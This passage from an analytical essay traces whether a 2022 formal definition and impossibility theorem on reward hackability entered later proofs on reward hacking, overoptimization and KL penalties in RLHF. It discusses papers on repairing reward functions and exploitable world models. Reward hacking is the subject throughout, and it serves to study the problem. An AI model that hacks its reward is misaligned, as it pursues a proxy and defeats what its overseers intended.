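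Existing tools better explain why learning theorists do not use the original definition. They wanted to know how regret falls as data accumulate, and offline reinforcement learning already offered coverage and pessimism. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* likewise adapts earlier work on learning from preferences to guarantee that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It uses hackability only in its corollaries about the final policy. The regret guarantee applies to a variant with extra exploration, while the corollaries concern the version the researchers tested, which lacks it.

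Timing does little to explain why some papers don't use the definition, except in the first month, when Gao and colleagues were finishing their measurements. If researchers had only needed time to absorb it, its use should have spread to later work on overoptimization. Some proofs used it in 2025 and 2026, but Aouad and colleagues and Dandapanthula and colleagues still did not in 2026. The new proofs may also involve fewer independent decisions to use it than they seem to, because *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* both list an author named Bhamidipaty at the University of Edinburgh, probably the same person.

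### What an impossibility result can do without entering later proofs

A defender of the 2022 definition could reply that its influence shouldn't be judged by its use in proofs. Theorem 1 rules out the possibility that an inexact proxy is safe for every policy. Researchers who accept this result have no reason to prove it again. They can cite it as their reason for restricting the policies, limiting the optimisation or measuring the damage.

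Some of the evidence fits this reply. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* restricts the comparison to two policies, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different definition because the theorem's result is so severe. The earlier work also influenced which research question one author of the 2023 posts on catastrophic Goodhart chose, but it was not used to answer that question.

The reply is less convincing for the training methods used in RLHF. The theorem cannot have been the original reason for the KL penalty, which was in use by 2019, three years before the theorem. The theorem also does not justify such a penalty, since policies close to a reference policy still include reversals. Huang and colleagues also do not cite Skalse and colleagues for their own restriction to policies that the data cover.
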